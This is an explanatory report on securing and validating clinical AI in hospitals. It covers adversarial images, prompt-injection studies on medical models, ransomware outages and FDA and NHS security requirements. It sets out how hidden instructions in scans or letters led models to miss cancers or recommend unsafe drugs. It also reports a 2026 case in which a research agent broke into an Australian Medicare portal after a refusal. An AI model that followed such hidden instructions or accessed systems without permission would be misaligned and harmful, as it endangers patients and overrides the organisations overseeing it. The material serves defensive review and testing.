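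Concern about manipulated medical images goes back largely to a 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues on adversarial images. An attacker alters these images too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that changes the model's answer. Random noise of the same size would usually not change the answer, so a model can pass the earlier checks for blurred images and unfamiliar scanners and still be vulnerable.

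*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in eye care, summarises why Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine was vulnerable. Medical images are highly standardised, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes in lighting or position. Many systems share the same basic design, so an attack on one may work on others. Experts also disagree about difficult images, which makes it hard to prove a particular answer wrong.

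One possible motive is money, because American health programmes may cover a procedure only if the patient meets set criteria. A dishonest clinic could submit another patient's scan, which requires no knowledge of AI. An altered image would work better if a human auditor might compare it with the patient's other scans. Either way, the patient could have an unnecessary procedure, and the false image could mislead later doctors.

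### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes, and the model follows them. The model receives the user's question and the attached document together, and cannot reliably identify which parts it should follow.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, skin photographs, views from inside the gut and microscope slides. The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to ignore the cancer.

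| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack worked on every type of image, even when the added text was hard for a person to see, though some of the less visible versions worked less well on the Claude models. Telling the models to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content did not protect those three either.

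The study's 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 594 separate images. Even without an attack, the 2024 models missed too many cancers for a hospital to rely on them. Researchers have extended this work to other medical tasks, for example in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

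Models that give medical advice in text are vulnerable too. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half contained a hidden instruction to recommend an unsuitable treatment, in some cases supported by invented research. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of the 108 without the instruction. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still recommended the unsafe treatment in 75 of the attacked conversations.

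In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, five times each. The models recommended thalidomide for a pregnant patient in 14 of the 15 attacked conversations and in none of the 15 conversations without an attack. The larger models were therefore vulnerable too. But the test covered only one scenario, so it is weak evidence about other requests, and newer models may respond differently.

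In this second test, the attack came from malicious code in the user's browser. An attacker with that much control could also change the model's reply before the patient sees it, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. A scan or letter from outside the hospital is a more distinctive danger because the sender does not have to break into anything.

A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If a model follows 1% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 documents has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker may also be able to choose which patient to target.

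### Leaks of patient data

A language model trained on clinical notes may memorise an unusual passage and repeat it to a stranger. Removing names from the notes does not fully solve this, because a rare disease, an age and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Some attackers try only to find out whether a person's data was in the training set. If the model was trained on records from an HIV clinic, confirming this could reveal the person's diagnosis.

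A model that can open patients' records while it is running can leak data it never memorised. Clusmann and colleagues note that outsiders can use prompt injection to extract private data. Staff can also leak data without an attacker. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns about clinicians who paste patient information into consumer tools outside the hospital's control.

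Ordinary data theft can expose far more people at once. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including one at the health insurer Medibank that affected about 9.7 million current and former customers. Another, at the electronic prescription company MediSecure, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

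A model connected to patient records is a better target when it is the only part of the system that outsiders can reach, as with a public chatbot. A thief who can copy the whole database has little reason to extract records from the model one at a time. Leaks through the model may be harder to notice, though, because each one can look like an ordinary answer.

### Ransomware and outages

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that staff cannot use them. On 3 June 2024, criminals used it against Synnovis, which tests blood, urine and tissue samples for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. They also stole patient data. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports delays to more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*, the attack also delayed 1,100 cancer treatments,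 and NHS data linked it to nearly 600 patient safety incidents.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the hospital trust said several factors had contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) calls it the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyber-attack caused or contributed to a death. Nobody has established that the patient would have survived with a prompt result. Earlier attacks may also have contributed to deaths that no one connected to them.

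Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* reports that the first official count of patient harm, from November 2024, was five moderate cases, 114 low-harm cases and no serious ones. The total later rose to 170 cases, including two severe ones, meaning permanent damage or life-threatening delays. A delayed diagnosis can take months to cause visible harm, so early counts after an outage are probably too low.

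An attack like the one on Synnovis, which did not target clinical AI, could still disrupt AI systems that depend on laboratory results. A sepsis alert that uses blood counts, as Epic's second model does, might keep running without them, but its scores would be unreliable just when doctors had the least other information. If the software stopped giving scores, a nurse might take the lack of alerts to mean that patients were well.

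Many hospitals rent access to a model that runs on a supplier's computers. If those computers fail, every hospital that uses them can lose the service at once, even if no hospital was attacked. The effect on patients depends on what staff can do without the model. A doctor who loses a note-writing tool can type the notes, but a breast-screening programme that has reduced its radiologists' hours may be unable to return to double reading. If it had cut staff to match the 44% fall in readings in the MASAI trial, it would need 79% more readings to do so.

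### When the system can act

An agent can turn a wrong output into a wrong action. Suppose a patient brings a letter from another clinic, and the letter contains a hidden instruction to record that the patient has no allergies. A model that only summarises letters would write a false summary, which the doctor might correct. An agent with permission to edit the record could delete a penicillin allergy, and every doctor who later prescribed for the patient would rely on the altered record.

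The danger increases with each permission the agent has. If it can order tests, a hidden instruction could make it cancel one, and staff might not notice until the result failed to arrive. If it can open records and send messages, a hidden instruction could make it send a patient's history to a stranger. When the agent works through a doctor's account, the hospital's logs may show its actions as the doctor's.

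*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. Poisoned text has to influence the model during training, whereas a hidden instruction only has to be in a document the agent opens.

The experiments by Clusmann, Lee and their colleagues measured what models wrote, so their success rates may not apply to agents. Hospital software could block forbidden actions that an agent attempts. It could also require a clinician to approve each action, but a clinician who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading the requests carefully.

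### AI systems that break into others

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while working on tasks their developers had set. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. They also accessed at least four Australian government sites without permission, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Investigators described the Medicare case as the first autonomous hack of a government website.

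Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then found a way into the Medicare portal without a password. There it retrieved non-public statistics and read parts of internal program files. Infobae reported that the statistics were aggregate figures with no personal information, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

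The Australian government did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion happened. OpenAI sent the report to an email address for tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The agency took another four days to confirm the flaw.

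Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, they include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and changing the criminal law to cover companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

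The incident apparently harmed no patients, and an internal research agent is a poor guide to how a finished hospital product would behave. Other companies' agents may also behave differently. Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites, though this was the company's own review. Hospitals still have reason for concern, because an agent with an ordinary research task got around a refusal by breaking into another organisation's website. A hospital with a forgotten website could be exposed in the same way, even if it uses no AI.

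### Unpatched systems and weak passwords

A hospital's security team could reasonably object that hidden instructions and altered pixels distract from more common problems, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and missing backups. The documented harm supports this objection. Ransomware greatly reduced the number of tests the London laboratories could process, and the largest Australian leaks of health data came from attacks on companies' ordinary computer systems. Even the Medicare agent got in through a flaw in an old portal, which a human attacker might also have found. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that an earlier audit had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". If AI agents make such flaws easier to find, fixing them becomes more urgent.

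However, fixing them would not stop a language model from following an attacker's instruction in a referral letter. The letter arrives through the normal channel, so the attacker does not need a stolen password or an unpatched server. Reported incidents are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. A hospital that discovers a missed tumour will probably assume that the model or the doctor made a mistake, and may never check the image for hidden text.

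Security priorities depend on the product. Prompt injection is hardly relevant to a sepsis alert that reads only numbers from the hospital's own laboratory, so money is better spent on backups and outage drills. An agent that reads letters from strangers and can change prescriptions needs testing against prompt injection before it gets that access, even if all the hospital's systems are patched.

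## What should a cyber-security review ask for?

A cyber-security review should ask for a diagram of the system and its data flows, a threat model, security controls, an inventory of software components, penetration test results, a plan for patching weaknesses, logs, and a rehearsed recovery plan. For clinical AI, it should also ask where the training data came from, who can change the model, and what the model may read and do. American law requires some of this evidence for medical devices that can connect to the internet. A note-writing tool that is not legally a device falls outside that law, so the hospital has to require the evidence in its contract.

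### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the American device statute in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that can connect to the internet, include software that their maker validated, installed or authorised, and have technical features that could be vulnerable to attack.

The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, even if its maker never meant it to go online. Almost any clinical AI that is legally a device will therefore be a cyber device, unless the government puts it on a published list of exemptions.

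A maker applying to sell a cyber device must supply a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing weaknesses after launch, and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components. The maker also needs processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must patch known unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle that it can justify, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

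These duties apply to applications made since 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. They apply to an older device only if its maker changes it in a way that needs FDA review. A hospital may therefore own a device from 2021 whose maker has never had to give FDA an inventory.

### The FDA guidance of February 2026

The FDA's guidance describes the evidence the agency expects in an application. Its recommendations are not binding, except where they restate duties in the statute, and makers can meet the law in other ways. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from 27 June 2025.

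The new version barely changed what makers have to show. On 2 February 2026, the FDA had moved its rules on manufacturers' quality systems to the international standard ISO 13485, but the security guidance still cited the old rules. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the FDA replaced those citations and removed a passage quoting the old design requirements. The agency used a procedure meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026). The standards organisation NSF also concluded that the substantive security requirements had not changed. A maker that followed the 2025 version should need to update its references but not repeat its tests.

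### European and British documents

The closest European equivalent is MDCG 2019-16 (2019, revised 2020), in which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains the security requirements of European device law. The AI Act adds a separate security duty for high-risk AI. IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, sets out how makers of health software should handle security throughout a product's life. The FDA accepts the standard as one possible framework and says it may meet part of the agency's testing recommendations.

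In England, suppliers complete the health service's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, introduced in 2021. The original form's requirements included a recent penetration test and a certificate of basic security. The criteria are useful for note-writing tools because they also cover products that aren't medical devices. NHS England can revise the form, so a buyer should check that the supplier has completed the current version.

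### The diagram and the threat model

Suppose a clinic rents a language-model tool that drafts notes and processes incoming letters. An app on the doctor's computer records the consultation and sends the audio to the supplier's server, which transcribes it and sends the text to a language model run by another company. The doctor corrects and signs the model's draft. The same model summarises letters from other hospitals and suggests changes to the patient's record, such as adding a new allergy.

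A good diagram shows all these parts, including the server that sends out updates, and every connection between them. The FDA recommends enough detail for an engineer to follow data, code and commands from any part to any other. For each connection, the maker should state what passes through it, how each end proves its identity, and what happens if it fails partway through a transfer. A single box labelled "secure cloud" would hide that a second company receives the clinic's letters.

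The FDA also wants a separate description of how one attack could harm many patients. Its example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at once and there are too few staff to watch every patient. The equivalent for the note-writing tool is a fault on the supplier's server that affects every clinic using the tool.

A threat model is a structured list of what an attacker could reach, how they could reach it, what harm could result, and what prevents it. The FDA advises makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or repeat messages. A threat model that relies on the hospital's firewall does not follow this advice. The threat model should also cover suppliers, maintenance and disposal, since a discarded computer may still contain patients' letters.

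The FDA recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit each security weakness. Risk managers usually estimate how often a fault will occur, but the FDA considers this impossible for attacks because past incidents don't predict what an attacker will do. A sequence of characters that makes the tool ignore the last page of a letter might appear by accident in one letter in a million, but an attacker could put it in every letter.

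### Controls, components and penetration tests

For each threat, the maker should provide a control and a test showing that it works. One of the most important controls is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The note-writing tool needs to open the record of the patient in the room, but not other patients' records. "We use industry-standard encryption" is a weak answer because encryption protects a letter on its way to the server but doesn't protect against a hidden instruction inside it.

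The software bill of materials helps when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. A hospital that has one for every product can search them for the component instead of asking every supplier. The FDA recommends that the bill be machine-readable and include the date when support for each component ends. The maker should also list known weaknesses and assess each one, since a flaw may be harmless if the product never uses the faulty part. A PDF from launch day is weak evidence because it will be out of date after the next update.

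In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the product. The FDA expects the report to describe the testers' independence and expertise, the test's scope, duration and methods, and the findings. If an outside company did the test, the maker should submit that company's original report and the maker's reasons for leaving any problem unfixed. A one-page certificate omits these details. Scope matters most for the note-writing tool, because testers could find no problems with the supplier's login page without ever sending the tool a malicious letter.

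Testers should also combine weaknesses, which the FDA calls vulnerability chaining. For example, the allergy deletion in the previous section required both a hidden instruction and an agent with permission to edit the record.

### Patches and logs

A good patching plan names the people who watch for new weaknesses, explains how outside researchers can report one, and commits the maker to deadlines. The FDA recommends tracking the share of known weaknesses the maker has patched, the time it takes to produce a patch, and the time it then takes to install the patch everywhere. The last figure can matter most. If the maker writes a patch in 10 days but hospitals take another 80 to install it, some patients are exposed for 90 days. The maker of a hosted tool can patch its own server for every clinic at once, but the app on each doctor's computer still needs an update.

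The plan should also give the end date for support. A hospital that keeps using the product after that date faces a growing risk, and the FDA expects the maker to explain this in advance.

Logs let investigators work out what happened. The FDA recommends recording events such as logins, configuration changes and unusual network traffic, and storing the logs off the device. The note-writing tool needs to log more than this. If an allergy disappears from a record, investigators need the original letter, the model's version and output, and the doctor's edits. Without the letter, they can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake by the model. The tool should also act under its own account instead of the doctor's. These logs contain patient data, so they need their own access limits and a deletion date.

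### What AI adds to the review

AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), known as CR515, covers security threats specific to machine learning in medical devices, from data collection to maintenance. AAMI (2026), the American standards body for medical equipment, says it published CR515 as a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer. The FDA included the report in an update to its recognised standards that took effect on 19 February 2026. Recognition lets makers cite the report in an application but doesn't require them to follow it. Arnett, writing in the trade magazine 24x7, suggests that hospitals can ask about it when they buy.

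Makers may face these questions anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning and access to personal data. The FDA asked some of them about products whose only connection was a USB port. The law firm advises companies on FDA submissions, so it sees only some of the agency's questions.

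The review should first add a question about where the training data came from and who has handled it. Pat Baird, who co-chaired the committee behind CR515, told TechNation that people from several organisations touch the data before it reaches a product. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft, recommends mapping data sources and controlling the companies that supply and label the data. It warns that a maker may mistake the effects of poisoning for natural drift. A maker with good records can trace a suspicious error to a batch of data and remove that batch. "We use publicly available data" is a weak answer, though the maker of a note-writing tool that uses another company's model may know little more than that, and then has to rely more on testing.

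The review should also ask whether the model in use is the one the maker tested. If the maker holds the model file, it can sign the file digitally, and the software can refuse to load a file whose signature doesn't match. A simple checksum is not enough, since the FDA points out that one common type detects accidental damage but does not protect against deliberate changes.

The maker of the note-writing tool can't check a signature on a model it reaches over the internet, so it depends on the provider to identify the version and give notice of changes. IMDRF recommends examining such a provider's credibility, version history, pace of updates and commitment to support. The maker can also send the model a fixed set of test letters every day. Because language models vary their wording, the maker should compare the clinical facts in the answers. These tests would detect a large change but could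 miss a rare new error.

The reviewer also needs a list of everything the model can read and every action it can take, with the software that enforces each limit. An instruction to the model not to open other patients' records is a weak limit, since a letter containing malicious instructions may cause the model to ignore it. A server that blocks access to those records will do so even if the model has been manipulated into requesting them.

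### Testing against hidden instructions

IMDRF recommends red teaming, in which a team probes a model for weaknesses. For the note-writing tool, the team could take 100 realistic letters and make a copy of each with a hidden instruction added, such as to leave out a cancer result or record that the patient has no allergies. The instructions should vary in wording, language and position, and some should be in images or white text. When an attack fails, the testers should change it and try again, as a real attacker would.

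A cyber-security review should ask for separate counts of false summaries and forbidden actions. If the model follows 5 of 100 attack instructions but the server blocks every attempted change to the record, the permission limits have worked, but the summaries are still unsafe. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is still about 3%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

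The test should also cover the unaltered letters, because genuine letters contain many instructions. A cardiologist may write "stop aspirin and repeat the blood test in two weeks". A filter that removes everything resembling a command could delete the most important sentence in the letter. The tool should report the cardiologist's advice to the doctor without acting on it, and the test should measure how often the tool omits such advice.

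### The completed threat model

This is how the main threats to the note-writing tool might look after the review:

| Asset | Entry point | Patient harm | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy list | Hidden instruction in a letter | A doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to | The tool can suggest changes but not save them | Send letters that order a deletion | A doctor approves a false suggestion |
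| Letter summary | Hidden instruction in a letter | Late treatment for cancer | A person reads the original of every letter that reports test results | Send letters that tell the model to omit a result | Staff put a letter in the wrong category |
| Other patients' records | The tool's account | Exposure or blackmail | The server opens only the current patient's record | Request another patient's record | The current patient's data can still leak |
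| Fine-tuning data | False corrections from a stolen staff account | The same error in many notes | The supplier checks corrections before training on them | Submit false corrections to a test copy | Subtle errors pass the check |
| Outside model | The provider changes the version | New omissions in notes | Fixed version and advance notice | Repeat the clinical and attack tests on each version | Errors too rare for the tests to detect |
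| Doctor's app | Altered update | False notes or stolen recordings | The app accepts only signed updates | Offer it an unsigned update and an altered one | A thief steals the supplier's signing key |
| The service itself | Ransomware or an outage at either company | Unread letters and missing notes | Manual procedure and backups | Disconnect the tool during a drill | Care is slower until the tool returns |

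The last column needs an owner for each risk. When a maker leaves a risk for the user to manage, the FDA calls this risk transfer and considers it appropriate only if the maker has explained the risk and the user can manage it. In the first row, the supplier relies on the doctor to notice a false suggestion. That is reasonable if the screen shows the relevant part of the original letter beside the suggestion and the doctor has time to read it. If the doctor has to approve 60 suggestions at the end of a clinic, automation bias makes this check much weaker. In that case, the clinic could turn off allergy suggestions and have staff enter allergies by hand.

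### Fallback, rollback and recovery

A product should fail in a way that staff can see. If the model is unavailable, the note-writing tool should mark each letter "not read" and keep it in a list for staff. A blank summary would be dangerous because a doctor might think the letter contained nothing important. A sepsis alert that loses access to blood results should show that it has no score. The FDA recommends that makers specify how far each part of a system can work alone when it loses its connections, including during long interruptions.

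Staff need a manual procedure they have practised for when the tool is unavailable. To practise, the clinic could disconnect the tool for an afternoon, have doctors type their notes, and ask clerks to sort the letters by urgency. The reviewer should ask for a record of when the last drill took place, who took part, how long the work took and what went wrong. A written procedure that nobody has tried is weak evidence, especially if some doctors have never worked without the tool.

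A drill also gives the clinic the figures it needs to set a time limit for restoring the service. Suppose the clinic receives 200 letters a day and staff can read 150 by hand, in the order they arrive. The backlog grows by 50 letters a day, so after three days it reaches 150, a full day's reading. If the clinic's rule is that no letter should wait more than a day, the supplier has to restore the service within three days or the clinic has to find more readers. The contract should measure the time from when the clinic loses the service, since the supplier may take hours to acknowledge the problem.

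When an update makes the tool worse, the quickest remedy may be to return to the earlier version. IMDRF recommends building in this ability, but the FDA advises against using it unless safety requires it, because an older version may have weaknesses that attackers already know about. If the supplier updates the model separately from the surrounding software, it can return to last month's model and keep this month's security patches. The FDA suggests signing each authorised return to an older version and recording it in the log. The supplier can return to an old model only if the outside company still offers it, so the contract between them should guarantee a period when both the old and new models are available.

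### Fast patches and careful testing

A patch that closes a security hole can also introduce a clinical error. Attackers can use the hole while the maker tests the patch, but an error in an untested patch could affect every patient at once. Section 524B partly addresses this problem by setting two timetables, so the maker can test an ordinary patch during the regular cycle and has to hurry only for critical weaknesses.

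The FDA also recommends separating security patches from new features, so that an urgent fix changes as little as possible. Makers should keep the tools and test sets they used for the original product so they can check a patch quickly. Under the agency's separate guidance on software changes, a patch that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device generally doesn't need a new application.

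The IMDRF draft suggests releasing updates only in batches, which gives attackers fewer opportunities to interfere with the update process. This is sensible for routine model improvements, but a critical patch should not wait for the next batch.

How much testing a patch needs depends on what it changes. If the supplier of the note-writing tool fixes a flaw in its login page, it should confirm that the fix works and that notes still reach the right patient, but it doesn't need to recheck thousands of notes for missing allergies. A new version of the language model could change any sentence in any note, so it needs the clinical tests again and probably a silent trial. The supplier can agree some of these tests with the regulator in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

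The FDA's categories of change fit language models less well. The FDA lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect security if the product's architecture, software structure and connections stay the same, and it asks for less security evidence for such changes. A new language model can meet these conditions and still follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. The agency says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but a hospital should ask for repeat attack tests with every new model.

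If a critical patch is not ready, the supplier can often temporarily disable the exposed function. A clinic that learns of a new way to hide instructions in letters could turn off letter reading that afternoon and keep using the tool for notes. Staff would read the letters themselves, as they had practised, while the supplier tested the patch.

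## What must the hospital check for itself, before and after the system goes live?

Before launch, a hospital has to check that a system reads its records correctly, performs well on its own patients and sends staff no more alerts than they can answer. It has to keep checking after launch, because patients, equipment and the software all change. Most American hospitals report doing some of this, but independent hospitals do it much less often than members of large groups.

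### What approval leaves open

A regulator approves a product for an intended purpose, usually on evidence from other hospitals. Even good evidence can leave the buyer with questions that only local data can answer. For example, Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model, and neither could have worked out its own threshold from the other's results.

Accurate software can also make care worse by disrupting clinical work. The Joint Commission (2025), the main accreditor of American hospitals, warns that even FDA-approved tools may require large changes to clinical workflows, which can lead to errors.

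### Checks before launch

The first check is data mapping, which means matching each input the software needs to the right item in the hospital's records. Suppose a sepsis alert needs lactate in millimoles per litre, but the laboratory reports milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 1 then arrives as 9, which the software treats as a sign of severe illness. Missing links are harder to spot. If the emergency department records temperature under a different code from the wards, its readings may never reach the software. A tester can pick 50 patients from different wards and compare the values in their records with those the software received.

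The hospital then sets the alert threshold based on how many alerts its staff can answer. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a month and 70 develop sepsis. At one threshold, the system catches 42 of them and one alert in five is correct, so there are 210 alerts a month, or about seven a day. A lower threshold catches 56, but only one alert in eight is correct, so there are 448 alerts a month, or about 15 a day. If the response team can see only ten patients a day and picks them at random from those flagged, it will reach 37 or 38 of the 56, fewer than the 42 it would reach at the higher threshold.

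A silent trial, described earlier, is the best test of performance on the hospital's own patients. It can't test the workflow, because nobody receives the alerts. Before launch, the hospital should follow practice alerts from the screen to the bedside on a day shift, a night shift and a weekend, and record who received each one and what they did.

The system needs a named owner with the power to switch it off, and a deputy for when the owner is away. The University of Michigan, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. A hospital that has to convene a committee first may take weeks. The owner should agree in advance what would justify switching the system off and what staff will do without it.

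### What American hospitals test

A 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs examined hospitals' use of predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of American hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a health system. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy "off the shelf" models, which may not suit their patients.

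Hospitals were also more likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks than models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers' suggestion that hospitals may wrongly assume administrative uses carry less risk. A model that selects outpatients for follow-up calls can harm those it leaves out.

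In a more recent federal survey, from 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). That figure includes hospitals that had tested only a few models, so it does not show that testing rose from 61%. The share that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.

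The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use the same stricter measure:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and hospitals in health systems grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. The survey's wording may explain part of this gap, because it asked about evaluations using data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large group could answer yes even if all the test patients came from the group's flagship hospital.

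The figures are also self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals responded. About 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy. An "evaluation" could be anything from a year-long silent trial to a brief check in a spreadsheet, so these surveys are better evidence of which hospitals test their models than of how well they test them.

In the same survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several groups may notice more problems than one would, but the hospital still has to decide which of them can stop the system at any hour.

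### American guidance and English standards

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued guidance for hospitals on 17 September 2025. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the guidance's seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, sets out actions hospitals can take on these elements. For risk and bias, a hospital should ask the supplier for its bias data and model card (a summary of how a model was built and tested), then test the model on local data and repeat the bias audit regularly.

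The Joint Commission's guidance is not binding. *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, by the law firm Katten, describes it as a high-level first standard that does not aim to validate individual tools. CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks. Hospitals should interpret these for their own circumstances, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

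The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, 2026). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn one. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not certify any product, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out. A certified hospital could still have a sepsis alert that misses half its cases, though it should find out sooner than a hospital with no monitoring.

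England has had formal safety standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to makers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, a hospital assesses the risks of deployment for itself. For an AI scribe, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells the hospital to appoint a safety officer too, and to prepare a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

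The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals used language models. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but said the standards lacked rules on AI governance and were weak on monitoring after launch. Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Since July 2025, the government has had the power to issue standards that health bodies must obey, and since February 2026 it has been able to bind software suppliers too, so future revisions will probably have more force.

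A consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that respondents were asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices and include cyber-security requirements.

Stronger duties will help only if hospitals can carry them out. HSSIB's investigation of electronic prescribing, *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, found that many NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, lacked the resources, skills or support to assess the software's safety properly. These trusts are unlikely to find AI easier to assess, because language models behave less predictably than prescribing software.

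### AI scribes outside device law

If a product is not legally a medical device, the hospital's checks may be the only independent ones. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the guidance on scribes from the first section, gives five examples of products outside device law: those that transcribe a consultation, summarise it, arrange it as structured data, suggest clinical codes or draft a letter, with a clinician reviewing the output. The exemption covers suggesting the code for asthma if the doctor said "asthma", but not deducing asthma from other things said in the consultation.

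Before this change, NHS England advised that a scribe which summarises with generative AI would probably be a medical device, and its supplier register required at least Class I registration, the lowest class. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a summarising tool selects what is important enough to include, which can influence treatment. The College expects clinicians and trusts to bear more responsibility when a summary is wrong.

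The college is right that choosing what to leave out is a clinical judgement, as the example of the missing penicillin allergy showed. It is less clear how much Class I registration protected patients, because nobody verifies the intended purpose that the maker declares. Registration did come with a duty to monitor the product in use, and hospitals now have to make sure someone still does.

Official advice to hospitals covers some of this gap. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trusts, NHS England and the MHRA expect boards to monitor risks, have clear routes for reporting incidents and review any new function that might turn a scribe into a medical device. The earlier NHS guidance recommends that hospitals collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the maker, and confirm that the scribe works for people with different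 accents. The supplier register is a weak substitute for these checks, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that the evidence is complete.

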